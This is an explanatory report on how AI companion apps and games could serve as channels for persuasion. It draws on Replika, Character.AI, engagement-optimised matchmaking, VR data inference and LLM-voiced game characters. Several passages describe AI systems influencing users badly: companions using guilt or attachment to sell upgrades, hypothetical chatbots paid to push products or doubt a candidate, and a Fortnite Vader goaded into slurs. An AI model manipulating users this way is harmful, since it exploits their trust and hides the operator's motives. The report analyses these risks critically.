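# Games and companion apps as channels for persuasive AI

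## Companion apps, games and the idea of a channel for influence

An AI companion is a conversational AI character that simulates a lasting personal relationship with its user. Companies sell companion apps mainly for such relationships, and the best known is Luka's Replika. General assistants such as ChatGPT have a different purpose, though people confide in them too. People confide less in video games, but game companies record play in great detail, and some studios have begun to use language models to write characters' lines during play. People who study AI persuasion are interested in companion apps and games because the operator knows a lot about the user, and the user may come to care about a character that the operator controls.

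Replika combines these things in one app. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, recorded five companion apps screen by screen in November 2025. Replika's sign-up begins with a long survey about the user's desires and mental health. The user then designs a character, who appears as an animated figure in a room that the user can decorate. A "diary" fills up with what the character supposedly did and thought while the user was away, and some entries seemed to the researchers to encourage more personal disclosure. Users also climb through levels and, according to Replika's help page, earn daily coins and bonus gems along the way. According to the same page, a Replika Pro subscription lets the user set the relationship to "Romantic Partner" and see messages and photos without a blur. The character stands in the background of the subscription screens and expresses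 pleasure when the user buys something for it.

Three advocacy groups took a harsher view in a January 2025 complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025) reports that they allege the character sends a blurred "romantic" image that opens an offer of the paid version when clicked, and that upgrade messages arrive at emotionally or sexually charged points in the conversation. Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups, also alleges in *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) that the design leads users into emotional dependence. Replika did not respond to Chow's requests for comment. The help page confirms that unblurred photos are a paid feature, but the claim about timing rests on the complaint.

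So a single product contains a person's answers about their mental health, a character they may grow fond of, and a shop. It is unknown whether the answers affect what the shop offers. Rauh and colleagues studied the app from the outside and could not see what the company does with the survey.

### How the products make money

A live-service game is one that its publisher keeps updating after release with new events, levels and items, so that people go on playing for months or years. Many cost nothing to start. Epic Games, for example, gives Fortnite away and sells a currency that players exchange for costumes and seasonal passes. Other publishers charge a monthly subscription or show advertisements, and many combine these methods.

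Companion apps earn money in much the same ways. Replika's relationship features cost $19.99 a month in 2023, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026). Replika now also sells a higher tier, Ultra, which it advertises as bringing deeper "emotional connection" and more context-aware replies. All five apps that Rauh and colleagues examined have an in-app currency, which makes it harder to see what a purchase costs in real money and leaves small balances that tempt the user back. One of them, HiWaifu, plays a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opens a chat. The sums are still modest. Rauh and colleagues cite a TechCrunch report from August 2025 that had companion apps on track to take in $120 million that year, which works out at roughly $360,000 for each app then active, though a few apps presumably take most of the money.

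All these sources of income depend on retention, the share of users who come back after a given time, such as a day or a month. Users who leave stop paying for subscriptions, buying costumes and watching advertisements. Operators therefore measure retention closely and reward people for returning. Replika and two of the other apps give users in-app currency for their first visit each day, and Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, describes Replika "quests" that reward users for tasks such as reading the chat diary.

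Keeping a subscriber is different from maximising their time in the app, and the distinction matters a little more for companion apps than for games because every reply from a language model costs the operator money. The most profitable companion subscriber is probably someone who chats in moderation and is attached enough to renew every month. Some developers have aimed at long conversations anyway. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023), an early warning about AI persuasion, describes Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that began at Microsoft's Asian arm in 2014. Its developers optimised it for the number of conversational turns per session, which by their own count reached 23, compared with nine in a text conversation between two people.

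### Replika since 2017

*Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) reports that Luka launched Replika in 2017 as a "digital monument" to a friend of its co-founder Eugenia Kuyda who had died. Kuyda hoped the app would give lonely people a supportive friend who was always there. The pandemic brought many of them to it. Rauh and colleagues note half a million downloads in April 2020, the largest monthly gain in the app's first three years.

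By 2023 the app had drawn over 25 million users. It ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and still had no long-term memory. *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts* (Kahn, 2023) gives the company's July figure of 2 million active users, of whom 500,000 paid. One in four is a high proportion for an app that anyone can use for free, and it suggests that the people who stay value the app a good deal. Many had shown this earlier that year, when they described the company's removal of erotic role-play as a heartbreak.

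Dmytro Klochko became chief executive in 2025. In 2026 the company rebuilt the whole platform as Replika 2.0, with lifelike 3D avatars, video calls and a new memory system. The company now counts more than 42 million users worldwide and describes the product as a complement to human relationships, not a replacement. If the share of active users were the same as in 2023, about 3 million people would be active, but the company's fact page gives no current number.

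### How many people use AI for companionship

The number of active companion apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 86 in 2024 and 337 in July 2025, according to Rauh and colleagues.

Demand is harder to measure because surveys define companionship differently. In the broadest recent one, the polling company Gallup questioned about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains the link. Use does not imply much devotion either. In most countries, young people were more likely to rate their AI companionship medium than high or low, and the share who called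 it high quality ranged from 12% in Poland to almost half in Australia.

Among adults, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found the same 33% in a representative sample of 2,028 people in the UK. The match is a coincidence, since the survey question included social interaction and emotional support as well as companionship, and covered only the past year. Regular use was much rarer, at 8% weekly and 4% daily. In the United States, Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27% of adult internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with AI. A third of that group, or about 9% of all adult internet users, consider the AI a friend.

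Most of this happens outside companion apps. In the UK sample, 68% of those who had sought company or support from AI had used a general-purpose assistant, and 5% had used a product made for companionship. The American survey covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. Interviews in *Digital Companionship* (2025) suggest how people come to use a general-purpose assistant this way. They opened ChatGPT for a practical purpose, their use spread to other parts of life, and many then began to worry about depending on it. Companion apps are the clearest case of an AI product that relies on users' attachment, but counting only their users would miss most of the people who turn to AI for company or support.

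### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication. Burtell and Woodside define AI persuasion more narrowly, as a process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of their users, and they sensibly do not require intent. Their example is LaMDA, a Google language model that convinced the engineer Blake Lemoine in 2022 that it was sentient, which Google had not intended. This matters for companion apps because a company can train a model to keep people subscribed without deciding, or even checking, how the model does it.

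Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of engaging it. It overlaps with persuasion. A lie that plays on someone's guilt is both, while a huge "subscribe" button next to a tiny "X" may manipulate people without telling them anything. In conversation, the two can be hard to tell apart.

Suppose a character in a game tells the player how her village starved, and the player, close to tears, gives her all his gold. Her story appeals to his feelings rather than offering an argument, but it would be odd to call this manipulation. He knows it is fiction, he came to be moved, and pity is a fitting response to the story. Now suppose the character will die in ten minutes unless he spends five real dollars. The game now uses his pity to get his money, and the countdown is there to stop him from thinking about it. Charging for a story people love does not seem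 to be the problem, since nobody complains when readers buy the next volume of a novel because they care about the hero. Those readers can see the price and have time to decide, and the hero's life does not depend on the sale.

A companion app can also manipulate a user with good intentions. Suppose a user mentions three weeks of chest pain, and the companion urges them to see a doctor. If it explains that such pain can be a sign of heart disease, it gives the user a true reason to go. If it instead says, "I can't sleep for worrying about you. If you cared about me, you'd go," it is manipulating the user, even though the outcome is good, because it relies on guilt and on the false claim that it is losing sleep. Some people would defend the second message, as they might defend a white lie to a stubborn relative, but whether manipulation is ever permissible is a separate question from whether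 the message is manipulative.

The hardest case, and the most ordinary, is a companion that promotes its own paid upgrade. Replika's page for the Ultra tier promises a companion that is "more thoughtful, emotionally aware, and personalized than ever before". On a sales page, readers recognize this as advertising and discount it. If the companion says in a chat that it could understand the user much better with Ultra, the user may listen as they would to a friend and lose sight of the seller's interest. A companion that said openly that Luka sells the upgrade, what it costs and what it does would be persuading the user, not manipulating them. Real products fall somewhere in between. Annotators who worked with Rauh and colleagues, for example, disagreed about whether a character thanking the user for a purchase was a manipulative design.

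A rough test is to ask whether the influence would still work if the user knew who was behind it and what they stood to gain. Praise for an upgrade would probably become less persuasive, but the medical advice would be just as persuasive. The test is rough because guilt can work even on people who see exactly what is going on.

### What makes a product a channel for influence

A product can manipulate a few people, but influencing many takes reach, knowledge of each user, the user's trust, frequent chances to speak to them, and someone with a motive to use all of these. Few older channels offer them all. A billboard reaches a whole city but shows everyone the same picture. A family doctor knows patients well and has their trust, but sees each one perhaps twice a year.

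Trust deserves the most attention. Burtell and Woodside draw on work by the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues, who identified what makes persuasion effective. The factors included the communicator's trustworthiness and perceived intentions, emotional content, the audience's predispositions and how long any change lasts. Users would see the intentions of a companion favorably if it seemed to want nothing from them, whatever its operator wants. They also cite interviews with Replika users, who came to share intimate details with the chatbot fairly quickly.

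Companion apps have the other elements in differing degrees. They have access to what users tell them and can talk to users daily, and some start conversations themselves. Any single app has moderate reach. The subscription screens make the commercial motive plain. Other motives have so far appeared only in hypothetical scenarios, such as Burtell and Woodside's restaurant that pays a chatbot to recommend it for dinner, or their virtual partner that casts doubt on a candidate after a televised debate. Popular live-service games have far more reach, and they have telemetry, the automatic record of what each player does. But most of them lack anyone whose opinion the player would take on a matter outside the game. An AI game character, whose dialogue a language model generates during play, might fill that gap.

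The hypothesis is that a product with both its users' personal data and their attachment allows an AI system or its operator to change what large numbers of people believe or do, more effectively than ordinary advertising or a chatbot without a relationship could. This requires several conditions. The data must help to choose a message, and attachment must make people more willing to accept what they hear, including on subjects unrelated to the relationship. The effects must last and add up across many users, and someone must have both the means and the wish to bring them about. Any of these conditions could fail while the others hold. For example, a company might know a great deal about its users without being any better at persuading them, or people might love a companion but ignore its views on politics.

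## What a game can learn about its players

Surveillance in games can involve three separate steps, which people who worry about it often confuse. A publisher collects data, such as when someone plays. It may infer something about the player from the data, for instance that they are impatient. It may then use the inference to change the game, perhaps by selling the player a way to skip a wait. These steps don't always occur together. A publisher can store years of records that nobody analyses. It can also change the game because it predicts that someone will quit tonight, without inferring anything about their character. Publishers routinely collect data and use it to adjust their games, but most of the evidence about inferring personal traits comes from laboratories.

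### From one evening's play to a player model

Suppose Maya plays an online football game on her phone. Each time something happens, the game sends the publisher's server a line recording the event, the time and her account number. She logs in at 20:02, loses a match 3–1 at 20:11, opens the shop a minute later, looks at a striker that costs $4.99 and leaves without buying. She loses again at 20:22 and closes the game nine seconds later. These lines are called telemetry, and they contain only a record of events, with no conclusions about Maya.

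The publisher's software then reduces the log to features, which are numbers that a statistical model can use. Maya's features are two losses in a row, one visit to the shop without a purchase, nine seconds between her last defeat and leaving, and a session of 20 minutes when she usually plays for 45. The publisher has trained its model on earlier players, whose later behaviour it knows. If players with similar numbers often stayed away for the following week, the model gives Maya a high probability of doing the same. That estimate and others, such as her skill and her chance of ever buying anything, make up her player model. The publisher can now find her an easier opponent, offer her the striker at half price on Wednesday morning, or leave her alone.

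Crepax and Mühlberg (2022), in *Upgrading the protection of children from manipulative and addictive strategies*, describe much the same cycle and say that software has about 20 minutes to identify likely quitters and buyers. They point out that players volunteer only a small part of the data. Publishers observe the rest or derive it from what they have observed, and a device can add readings from its camera, microphone, motion sensors and GPS receiver. Kröger, Raschke and colleagues (2023), in *Surveilling the gamers*, classify the kinds of data that games gather. Players rarely notice the collection because it is "woven into a game's environment", a phrase of Kröger's that Melhart, Togelius and colleagues (2023) quote in *The Ethics of AI in Games*. Maya cannot withhold this data the way a shopper can leave a survey blank, because playing football shows how she plays.

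Publishers routinely change games in response to such data. *Experimentation in Gaming* (Runge, 2025), a guide for developers that draws on industry experience, describes how publishers run randomised tests on live games. They might give one group of players a harder level or a bigger discount and compare what the groups do. Publishers test difficulty, rewards, matchmaking, advertising and prices in this way, and some then adapt these to individual players. Marketers want to personalise prices, but game teams object that this is unfair. Runge has often seen them compromise by varying prices by country, with the highest no more than double the lowest, and then sending targeted offers to individual players. Discounts that only some players receive still personalise the price, but presumably they anger people less.

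It is harder to establish what else publishers do, because the industry treats its player models as trade secrets. Melhart and colleagues cite a review of 13 patents on making money from games, nearly all of which described using player data to decide when to show an advertisement or an offer, though a patent doesn't show that a company used the method. Actual player files are rarely seen, but Crepax and Mühlberg cite a 2022 investigation that found 186 attributes recorded for a single online gambler, including their favourite games and their susceptibility to marketing.

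Melhart and colleagues note that an adaptive system can use even an inaccurate player profile to great effect. A digital striker in a football game costs the publisher almost nothing to supply, so it can afford to send a half-price offer to many players who were never going to leave.

### Inferring personality and health from play

For influence outside the game, it matters more whether Maya's play reveals what kind of person she is, because a political campaign, for example, has little use for her goal difference.

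*Modeling Player Personality Factors from In-Game Behavior and Affective Expression* (Habibi, Pfau and Seif El-Nasr, 2023) used data from 62 people who had each spent an hour in a laboratory playing a modified version of the role-playing game Fallout: New Vegas. Players could explore a western-style town, accept quests, steal, fight or talk to the residents. The researchers counted how often each player took about twenty kinds of action, such as sneaking, looting or shooting a corpse, and adjusted the counts for time. They then trained a model to predict the players' scores on personality questionnaires. It did best on openness, one of the Big Five personality traits, accounting for a third of the variation between players (R² = 0.33). Players who spent a lot of time sneaking tended to score lower on openness, and those who shot corpses tended to score higher on anger.

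A third would be impressive if it held up, but the researchers tested the model on only a fifth of the players, about a dozen people. They also tested many traits, drawn from seven questionnaires, and so many attempts would produce a few good-looking results by luck alone. They call the study exploratory, and they could not predict some of the traits at all.

The older studies that Habibi and colleagues review are not much more convincing. One team used data from the same Fallout game and got 52% right for agreeableness, 26% for extraversion and 37.5% for gender, which is worse than tossing a coin. A study of 1,040 World of Warcraft players linked personality to activities such as killing, but Habibi and colleagues object that it relied on whichever activities already correlated best with the scores, a choice that makes a model look better than it is. The creators of a small puzzle game reported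 77.5% accuracy in sorting 50 players into Myers-Briggs personality types, but explained little about how they had tested it.

A large publisher could probably do better than any of these, since it has millions of players instead of 62. Gameplay data doesn't include personality scores, but the publisher could ask a few thousand players to fill in a questionnaire and train a model on the answers. Runge lists player surveys among the normal tasks for a live game. It is unclear from the published studies how much the extra data would help, and some traits may not show in the way people play.

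Virtual reality reveals far more about players, because the headset and hand controllers report their positions at least 60 times a second. In *Exploring the Privacy Risks of Adversarial VR Game Design*, Nair, Garrido and colleagues (2022) built an escape-room game to find out how much a dishonest developer could learn about players. Fifty people played it for 10 to 20 minutes each. The game is set in an office building where solving each puzzle unlocks the next door, and many of the puzzles double as tests. People with red-green colour blindness cannot solve one of them. Another makes players stretch out their arms, which measures their wingspan, and a third makes them squat, which gives a rough idea of their fitness. Several rooms contain disguised items from the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a test that helps doctors diagnose dementia. Some rooms measure little and are there to hide the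 purpose of the others.

From this the researchers estimated height to within 7 cm for 94% of players. They used delays in the network connection to locate 94% of players to within 500 km. They also identified gender correctly for 98% and age to within 18 months for everybody. Some of these figures make the method look more accurate than it is. It identified the dominant hand of 96% of players, but 94% were right-handed, so always guessing "right" would have done almost as well. The age estimates were tested on a group of 50 and would probably be off by more than 18 months quite often among the general public.

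The participants also knew that the game was collecting data about them, and the researchers did some jobs by hand that a finished game would have to automate, such as registering the passwords that players spoke aloud. The experiment shows what a developer could do, not that any developer has done it. Nair and colleagues describe a separate study that used motion recordings from ordinary play to identify individuals among 55,541 players of a popular virtual-reality game with 94% accuracy. Someone who opened a new account under a false name would still move in the same way, and so might still be identified.

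### Matching players to keep them playing

A publisher can affect what players do without knowing anything about their personality or health. Most matchmaking systems for two-player online games pair people of similar skill, on the theory that players enjoy a close match. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017), written partly at the publisher Electronic Arts, instead proposed pairing players so that as few as possible quit.

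Their system, engagement-optimised matchmaking, starts from the skill ratings of two players and estimates how likely each is to win. It then estimates how likely each would be to stop playing after a win, a loss or a draw, given their recent results and how often they play. If we leave out draws, a player's risk of quitting after a particular match is:

risk = (chance of winning × risk after a win) + (chance of losing × risk after a loss)

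The system pairs off everyone who is waiting so that the total of these risks is as low as possible. Hundreds of players can be paired in far too many ways to check one by one, but standard algorithms find the best way quickly.

In an invented example, Maya is waiting with three other players. Ana is the best of the four, followed by Maya, Theo and Dev. Maya has just lost twice and is close to giving up for the night. Dev plays mainly to pass the time and does not care about the result.

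| Player | Risk of quitting after a win | Risk of quitting after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3% | 4% |
| Maya | 2% | 10% |
| Theo | 3% | 5% |
| Dev | 4% | 4% |

Suppose the better player wins 60% of the time against someone ranked one place below, 80% against someone two places below and 90% against someone three places below. If Maya plays Ana, she has a 40% chance of winning, so her risk of quitting is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 10%, or 6.8%. If she plays Dev, she has an 80% chance of winning and her risk falls to 3.6%. Repeating this calculation for everyone gives three totals.

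| Matches | Ana | Maya | Theo | Dev | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana–Maya and Theo–Dev | 3.4% | 6.8% | 3.8% | 4.0% | 18.0% |
| Ana–Theo and Maya–Dev | 3.2% | 3.6% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 15.4% |
| Ana–Dev and Maya–Theo | 3.1% | 5.2% | 4.2% | 4.0% | 16.5% |

Matching by skill would produce the first row. Engagement-optimised matchmaking produces the second, which gives Maya an opponent she will probably beat but matches Theo with Ana, who will probably beat him. This keeps only about one more player for every 38 such rounds, but a popular game runs an enormous number of rounds.

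Real players seem to react to their recent results. In one of Electronic Arts' games, 5.1% of players who had just lost three matches in a row stopped playing for at least a week. The rate was about half that among players who had lost two and then won, and 3.7% among those who had won three in a row. Chen and colleagues conclude that a fair match is not always the best way to keep people playing. In the simplest case, where only the latest result matters, close matches keep the most people playing if two players who draw are less likely to quit than a winner and a loser, and the fewest if they are more likely to quit.

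To test their system, the researchers built a simulation from 36.9 million matches that 1.68 million people had played in the first half of 2016. With 200 to 500 players waiting, the system kept between 0.3% and 1.1% more of them after one round than matching by skill did. With 100 waiting, it kept slightly fewer. The paper compounds the average gain of 0.7% over 20 rounds to reach 15%, which is too generous, because nearly half of the simulated players stopped after each match and few would remain for the twentieth. The simulation also used the same model to choose the pairs and to decide who quit, so it could not test whether the model was right about real people.

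Electronic Arts sought to patent the idea in *Multiplayer video game matchmaking system and methods*, which describes predicting whether a waiting user will leave if matched with particular others. Neither the patent nor the simulation shows that the company has used the system in a live game. But Runge lists matchmaking among the things that publishers test after launch, and warns that players may see such tests as unfair. Researchers have continued to develop the mathematics. *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games* adds computer-controlled opponents and advantages that players can buy, both of which change which pairing is best.

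Chen and colleagues also note that the system could optimize for something other than retention, such as spending. A publisher could then match Maya against someone who owns the striker she looked at in the shop. Neither version does well on the test of whether the influence would still work if the player knew about it, since a win means less once you learn that somebody picked your opponent to lose. Matching players to increase spending comes close to a dark pattern, a design that benefits its maker at the user's expense.

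The system needs only a skill rating, the last ten results and a count of recent matches to decide whether Maya gets an easy game. The same information would be almost useless for changing her mind about anything else.

### Characters that players can talk to

In a conventional game, the player picks a line from a menu and the character gives a reply written in advance. Irvin, Bhargava and Knox explain in *AI Companion Legislation in the United States* that a character run by a language model can respond to whatever the player types or says, and can remember earlier conversations from one session to the next. A character with both abilities begins to resemble a companion app. Connecticut exempts game characters from its companion law only if they cannot stray from the game.

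Long-term memory is still uncommon in game characters that run on language models. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026), a review of 42 research papers, found short-term memory in 60% of them but long-term memory in only 31%. Replies took between 2.6 and 15 seconds, which is slow for combat. The review also lists cost, age ratings and quality control among the obstacles to commercial use. Quality control is difficult because studios cannot proofread dialogue that is generated during play.

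Epic Games put such a character in front of a mass audience in 2025, when it added Darth Vader to Fortnite. Players who had him in their squad could hold down a button and talk to him through their microphones. Google's Gemini model produced the replies, and ElevenLabs software spoke them in the voice of James Earl Jones, who had died the year before. According to Disney, Jones's family supported the project. GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* reports that players quickly got Vader to swear and that Epic told a reporter it had issued a fix within 30 minutes. Irvin and colleagues also report insults and racial slurs. Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* quotes Epic's explanation that Vader would leave the squad of anyone who kept trying to make him break his rules.

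Disney and Epic had strong reasons to protect Darth Vader, one of the most famous characters in film, but they still could not fully control what he said. The players who made him swear were trying hard to make him misbehave. An operator using a character to push a product or an opinion would mostly be dealing with people who were not trying to resist, so the Vader case is weak evidence that the operator would struggle to do this reliably.

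In April 2026 Epic began letting people who build their own games inside Fortnite experiment with the same kind of character, though they could not yet publish the results. Epic Games (2026) describes a conversation that opens a city's gates if the player succeeds, and a system that adjusts the difficulty to the player's performance. Insider Gaming's *Fortnite Adds New AI-Powered Conversations Feature* reports that the characters can remember events from the current session. Outlook Respawn's *Epic Launches AI Voice NPCs & Disney Shooter in Fortnite UEFN* (2026) reports a new rule against characters that give medical advice or offer virtual romance, which limits their overlap with companion apps.

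Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction*, found that players trusted characters less when the characters could answer them freely. They wrote a game in which a new student organises a campus festival, and randomly assigned 130 people to one of two versions. In one, the characters followed a script and players chose from a menu. In the other, players wrote whatever they liked and GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, produced the replies.

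People who played the AI version felt freer but found the game more tiring and harder to use. Their trust was 0.41 standard deviations lower, a moderate gap. They did not enjoy the game more overall or feel more strongly that they were with someone real.

The two versions differed both in how players entered their words and in who wrote the replies, so some of the tiredness probably came from typing. Players of the AI version were also less sure how the characters would respond, which may explain part of the loss of trust. A better model could reduce that uncertainty. More importantly, the experiment covered a single play-through with characters the players had just met. The results are a reason to doubt that free conversation creates trust by itself, but they don't show what happens after months with the same character.

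### What speech reveals that button presses do not

Maya's telemetry shows that she left nine seconds after a defeat, and the publisher's model classifies her as a frustrated player. But she may have left because her baby woke up, or because she had just lost her job and decided against spending $4.99. No amount of button-press data would distinguish these reasons, but she might mention either one to a character who asked why she was leaving. Irvin and colleagues give the example of an AI bartender in a virtual tavern who responds to whatever players say, including disclosures about their real lives. Players who can speak freely can bring up family, illness, money and politics in a game that is about none of them, while a menu records only the choices its designer thought of.

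Players' voices also reveal information about them, whatever words they say. In the escape-room experiment, existing software identified players' gender from their voices with 98% accuracy and their ethnicity with 66%. Nair and colleagues point out that a game can also get players to say particular words, for example by making them speak a password.

A developer can use all this without reading transcripts. Epic Games' *Create a Persona in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* describes a feature called structured output, in which the language model returns data along with its reply. Hsu and colleagues used a similar method for the part of their game where players befriend another student. After each message, the model returned a line of dialogue and a number between −5 and 15 for how much the player's words had changed the character's opinion of them. This number was added to a total that started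 at 20, and the character agreed to help with the festival when the total reached 100. With a different instruction, a developer could use the same method to score how lonely a player sounds, or how worried about money.

Such scores could easily be wrong, because people in games say things they do not mean. A player who tells Darth Vader that he has betrayed all his friends is probably just role-playing. Telemetry is less prone to this problem, because a reaction time or a habit of playing at three in the morning is hard to fake. A publisher would learn most by checking what players say against what they do.

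Epic appears to keep little of what players say. According to Disney, Epic processes the audio to generate Vader's replies but stores neither the recording nor a transcript, and children under 13 need a parent's permission to talk to him. For conversation between players, Epic Games' *More details on how we built voice reporting* explains that recent audio stays in the memory of the players' own devices unless one of them reports it. Conversation with a character has to leave the device because a language model must process it. Epic's April 2026 announcement says that this happens on Google's systems, while Epic Games' *LLM Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* refers to models that Epic hosts itself, so the company that handles a player's voice may depend on the version. Disney's assurance covers only audio and transcripts, so a game could still keep a loneliness score as telemetry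 after the recording is gone.

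## What people tell companion apps and who controls the record

Game publishers learn about players mainly by watching what they do, but companion app operators can also ask users about themselves, and many people answer at length.

Suppose Daniel installs a companion app a month after his divorce. Its sign-up survey, like Replika's, covers what he wants from a companion and how his mental health has been, and he answers that he is lonely and sleeps badly. That evening he tells his companion that he has started drinking on weeknights and that his brother has stopped returning his calls. Within a few hours the operator has facts about Daniel's health, marriage and drinking that he may not have told his doctor, along with information about his brother, who never installed the app.

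### How a conversation becomes a record

A language model does not retain anything between conversations by itself. For Ruth to ask on Monday how Daniel's weekend went, the app has to store what he wrote and feed it back to the model. Apps commonly keep the whole transcript and have a model write short notes from it, such as "drinks on weeknights since the divorce". When Daniel sends a message, software searches for the most relevant notes and adds them to the model's input. This looks to Daniel like Ruth's memory, but the notes also give the operator a summary of him that is much easier to search than months of chat.

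Rauh and colleagues found memory features in Replika, Nomi and Paradot. Users generally want these features, because without them they would have to explain something like a divorce again in every conversation. That makes the standard privacy advice, to collect as little data as possible, hard to apply to these apps.

The transcripts can become very long. On Character.AI, people create characters and talk to those made by others. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* reports that users talk to the same characters for weeks or months and that the company stores every exchange. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) describes a US Justice Department filing, according to which the platform had 12 million monthly users in October 2026, who typically spent two hours a day on it. The figures probably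 come from the company, which had reason to make its users sound devoted because it was looking for a buyer. But even one hour a day would add up to 30 hours a month, compared with less than four hours for a weekly 50-minute therapy session.

Voice calls and pictures reveal details that users may not mean to share. A voice reveals as much here as it does in a game, and a photo of dinner may show the view from the kitchen window. When Rauh and colleagues tested the five apps, they protected themselves by using factory-reset phones, untraceable accounts, and computer-generated speech instead of their own voices. Ordinary users rarely take these precautions, and Linky even suggested that they turn off their VPN, a service that hides a device's network address.

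How much people disclose also depends on what the character does. People often respond to a confidence with one of their own, so a character that talks about its worries gives the user a reason to share theirs. Replika's diary seems to work this way, since its entries give the user something personal to discuss. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues found in an experiment that people disclose more to relationship-seeking AI, which behaves as if it wants a bond.

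### Confidences compared with telemetry

Maya's play would give a football game's publisher only a shaky estimate of whether she is an anxious person. The operator of Daniel's app could give a language model his transcript and ask what he is afraid of. The answer would probably include his reasons and the names of the people involved, the details someone would need to write a message tailored to him.

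Daniel has more control over what he reveals than Maya does. He can lie or leave things out, and he can be wrong about himself. He might tell Ruth he has cut down on drinking because he wishes he had. As in games, though, the operator can check such statements against telemetry, such as when he opens the app.

People who volunteer a fact are not agreeing to every use of it. Daniel mentioned his drinking because he wanted sympathy, and he would probably object if the app used it to time an offer or passed it to an insurer. Maya never chose to tell the publisher anything, so she has less sense that it is keeping her secrets. Daniel expects more confidentiality, but what the operator may do depends on the law and a privacy policy he has probably not read.

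### What companies may do with the record

Rauh and colleagues read the privacy policies and terms of the five apps as they stood in December 2025. Linky and Nomi both said they could use data for "any purpose". This conflicts with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which requires companies to name specific purposes when they collect personal data and to use it only in ways compatible with those purposes. Neither company told users everything the law requires about their rights.

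The other policies were vague on important points. HiWaifu's terms left it unclear whether the company shares users' messages with third parties, and Paradot's left it unclear how much users can control tracking. The researchers also could not tell from the documents whether companies may use conversations to train AI models.

"Any purpose" may be narrower than it sounds. Rauh and colleagues quote only those two words, and American companies often use such wording for data with people's names removed. But removing names does little to make intimate conversations anonymous. Sydney Saubestre, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Smalley that several months of supposedly anonymous chats can easily identify someone. Anyone who knew Daniel would recognise him from the recent divorce, the silent brother and the drinking.

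Reading these policies carefully still gives users only limited protection, because companies can change them. Under the terms of Nomi, HiWaifu, Paradot and Linky, changes took effect immediately and without notice to users. Someone could confide in a character for a year and then find that the company had changed the rules.

There is much less evidence about what companies actually do than about what they allow themselves to do. Personalised replies are the only use of their conversations that every user can see, because the character brings up things they said earlier. The evidence on training is ambiguous. HiWaifu tells users that subscribing will help improve its language models, which could mean that it trains on their chats or only that it spends their money on development. It also shows video advertisements, but nobody has established that it uses conversations to choose them.

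Character.AI is a clearer example of a company drawing conclusions about its users. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the company flagged some users and gave them internal risk scores. It presumably did this for safety, and most people would want it to notice a user who was thinking about suicide. But the risk scores also became part of the record, and the company later offered them for sale with the chats.

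Advertisers would have uses for such a record. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, has warned that advertising firms and data brokers could exploit Character.AI's chats (Rijo, 2026, *What the therapist bot heard*). The warning is a prediction about what a buyer might do. *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the November bid covered the company's advertising-network accounts. The accounts show that the company dealt with such networks, but not that anyone used a conversation to decide who saw which advertisement.

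### Italy's case against Replika

Regulators can demand answers that outside researchers cannot. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry into Replika on its own initiative after reading press reports and making preliminary checks. Its decision lists the app's privacy policy and openness with users among the reasons. The Garante ordered the app blocked on 2 February 2023, issued a further order that June, and reached its final decision on 10 April 2025.

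The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, published an English summary of the findings, *AI: the Italian Supervisory Authority fines company behind chatbot “Replika”*. The Italian authority found that, until the day of the block, Replika's owner Luka had not identified a legal basis for its use of people's data. Under the GDPR, a company needs a recognised ground for each use of personal data, such as the person's consent or the need to provide a service they signed up for. The need to provide a service might cover storing Daniel's messages so that Ruth can answer him, but it would not obviously cover using them to develop a new product. Luka had not set out which ground applied to which use, and its privacy policy was inadequate in several other respects.

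The regulator also found that, before the block, Luka had no way of checking users' ages at registration or later, although the company said it excluded minors. Luka had since introduced age checks, but technical assessments found that these still had several deficiencies.

The Garante fined Luka €5 million for failing to justify its use of the data or explain it properly, and ordered it to comply with the GDPR. The Garante published no finding that Luka sold conversations, used them to choose advertisements or used them to manipulate anyone. The findings on legal basis describe the company as it was in early 2023, before its present management took over and the app was rebuilt.

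Garante Privacy's Italian press release, *AI: Il Garante sanziona la società che gestisce il chatbot “Replika”*, announced a new investigation into how Luka trained the model behind the app. This investigation may matter more than the part of the case already decided. According to the EDPB, it covers the legal bases for using personal data throughout the life of the system.

Training is harder to reverse than storage. A company can delete Daniel's transcript, but if it has trained a model on his messages, they have slightly changed many of the numbers inside the model. The company has no simple way to undo those changes and may have to retrain the model without his messages. Luka might therefore correct its privacy policy in a week and still be running a model trained on conversations it had no right to use. The second inquiry would have to establish whether this happened. According to a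 note on the press release, a legal challenge to the decision was also pending. As of early December 2026, neither the challenge nor the inquiry appears to have a public outcome.

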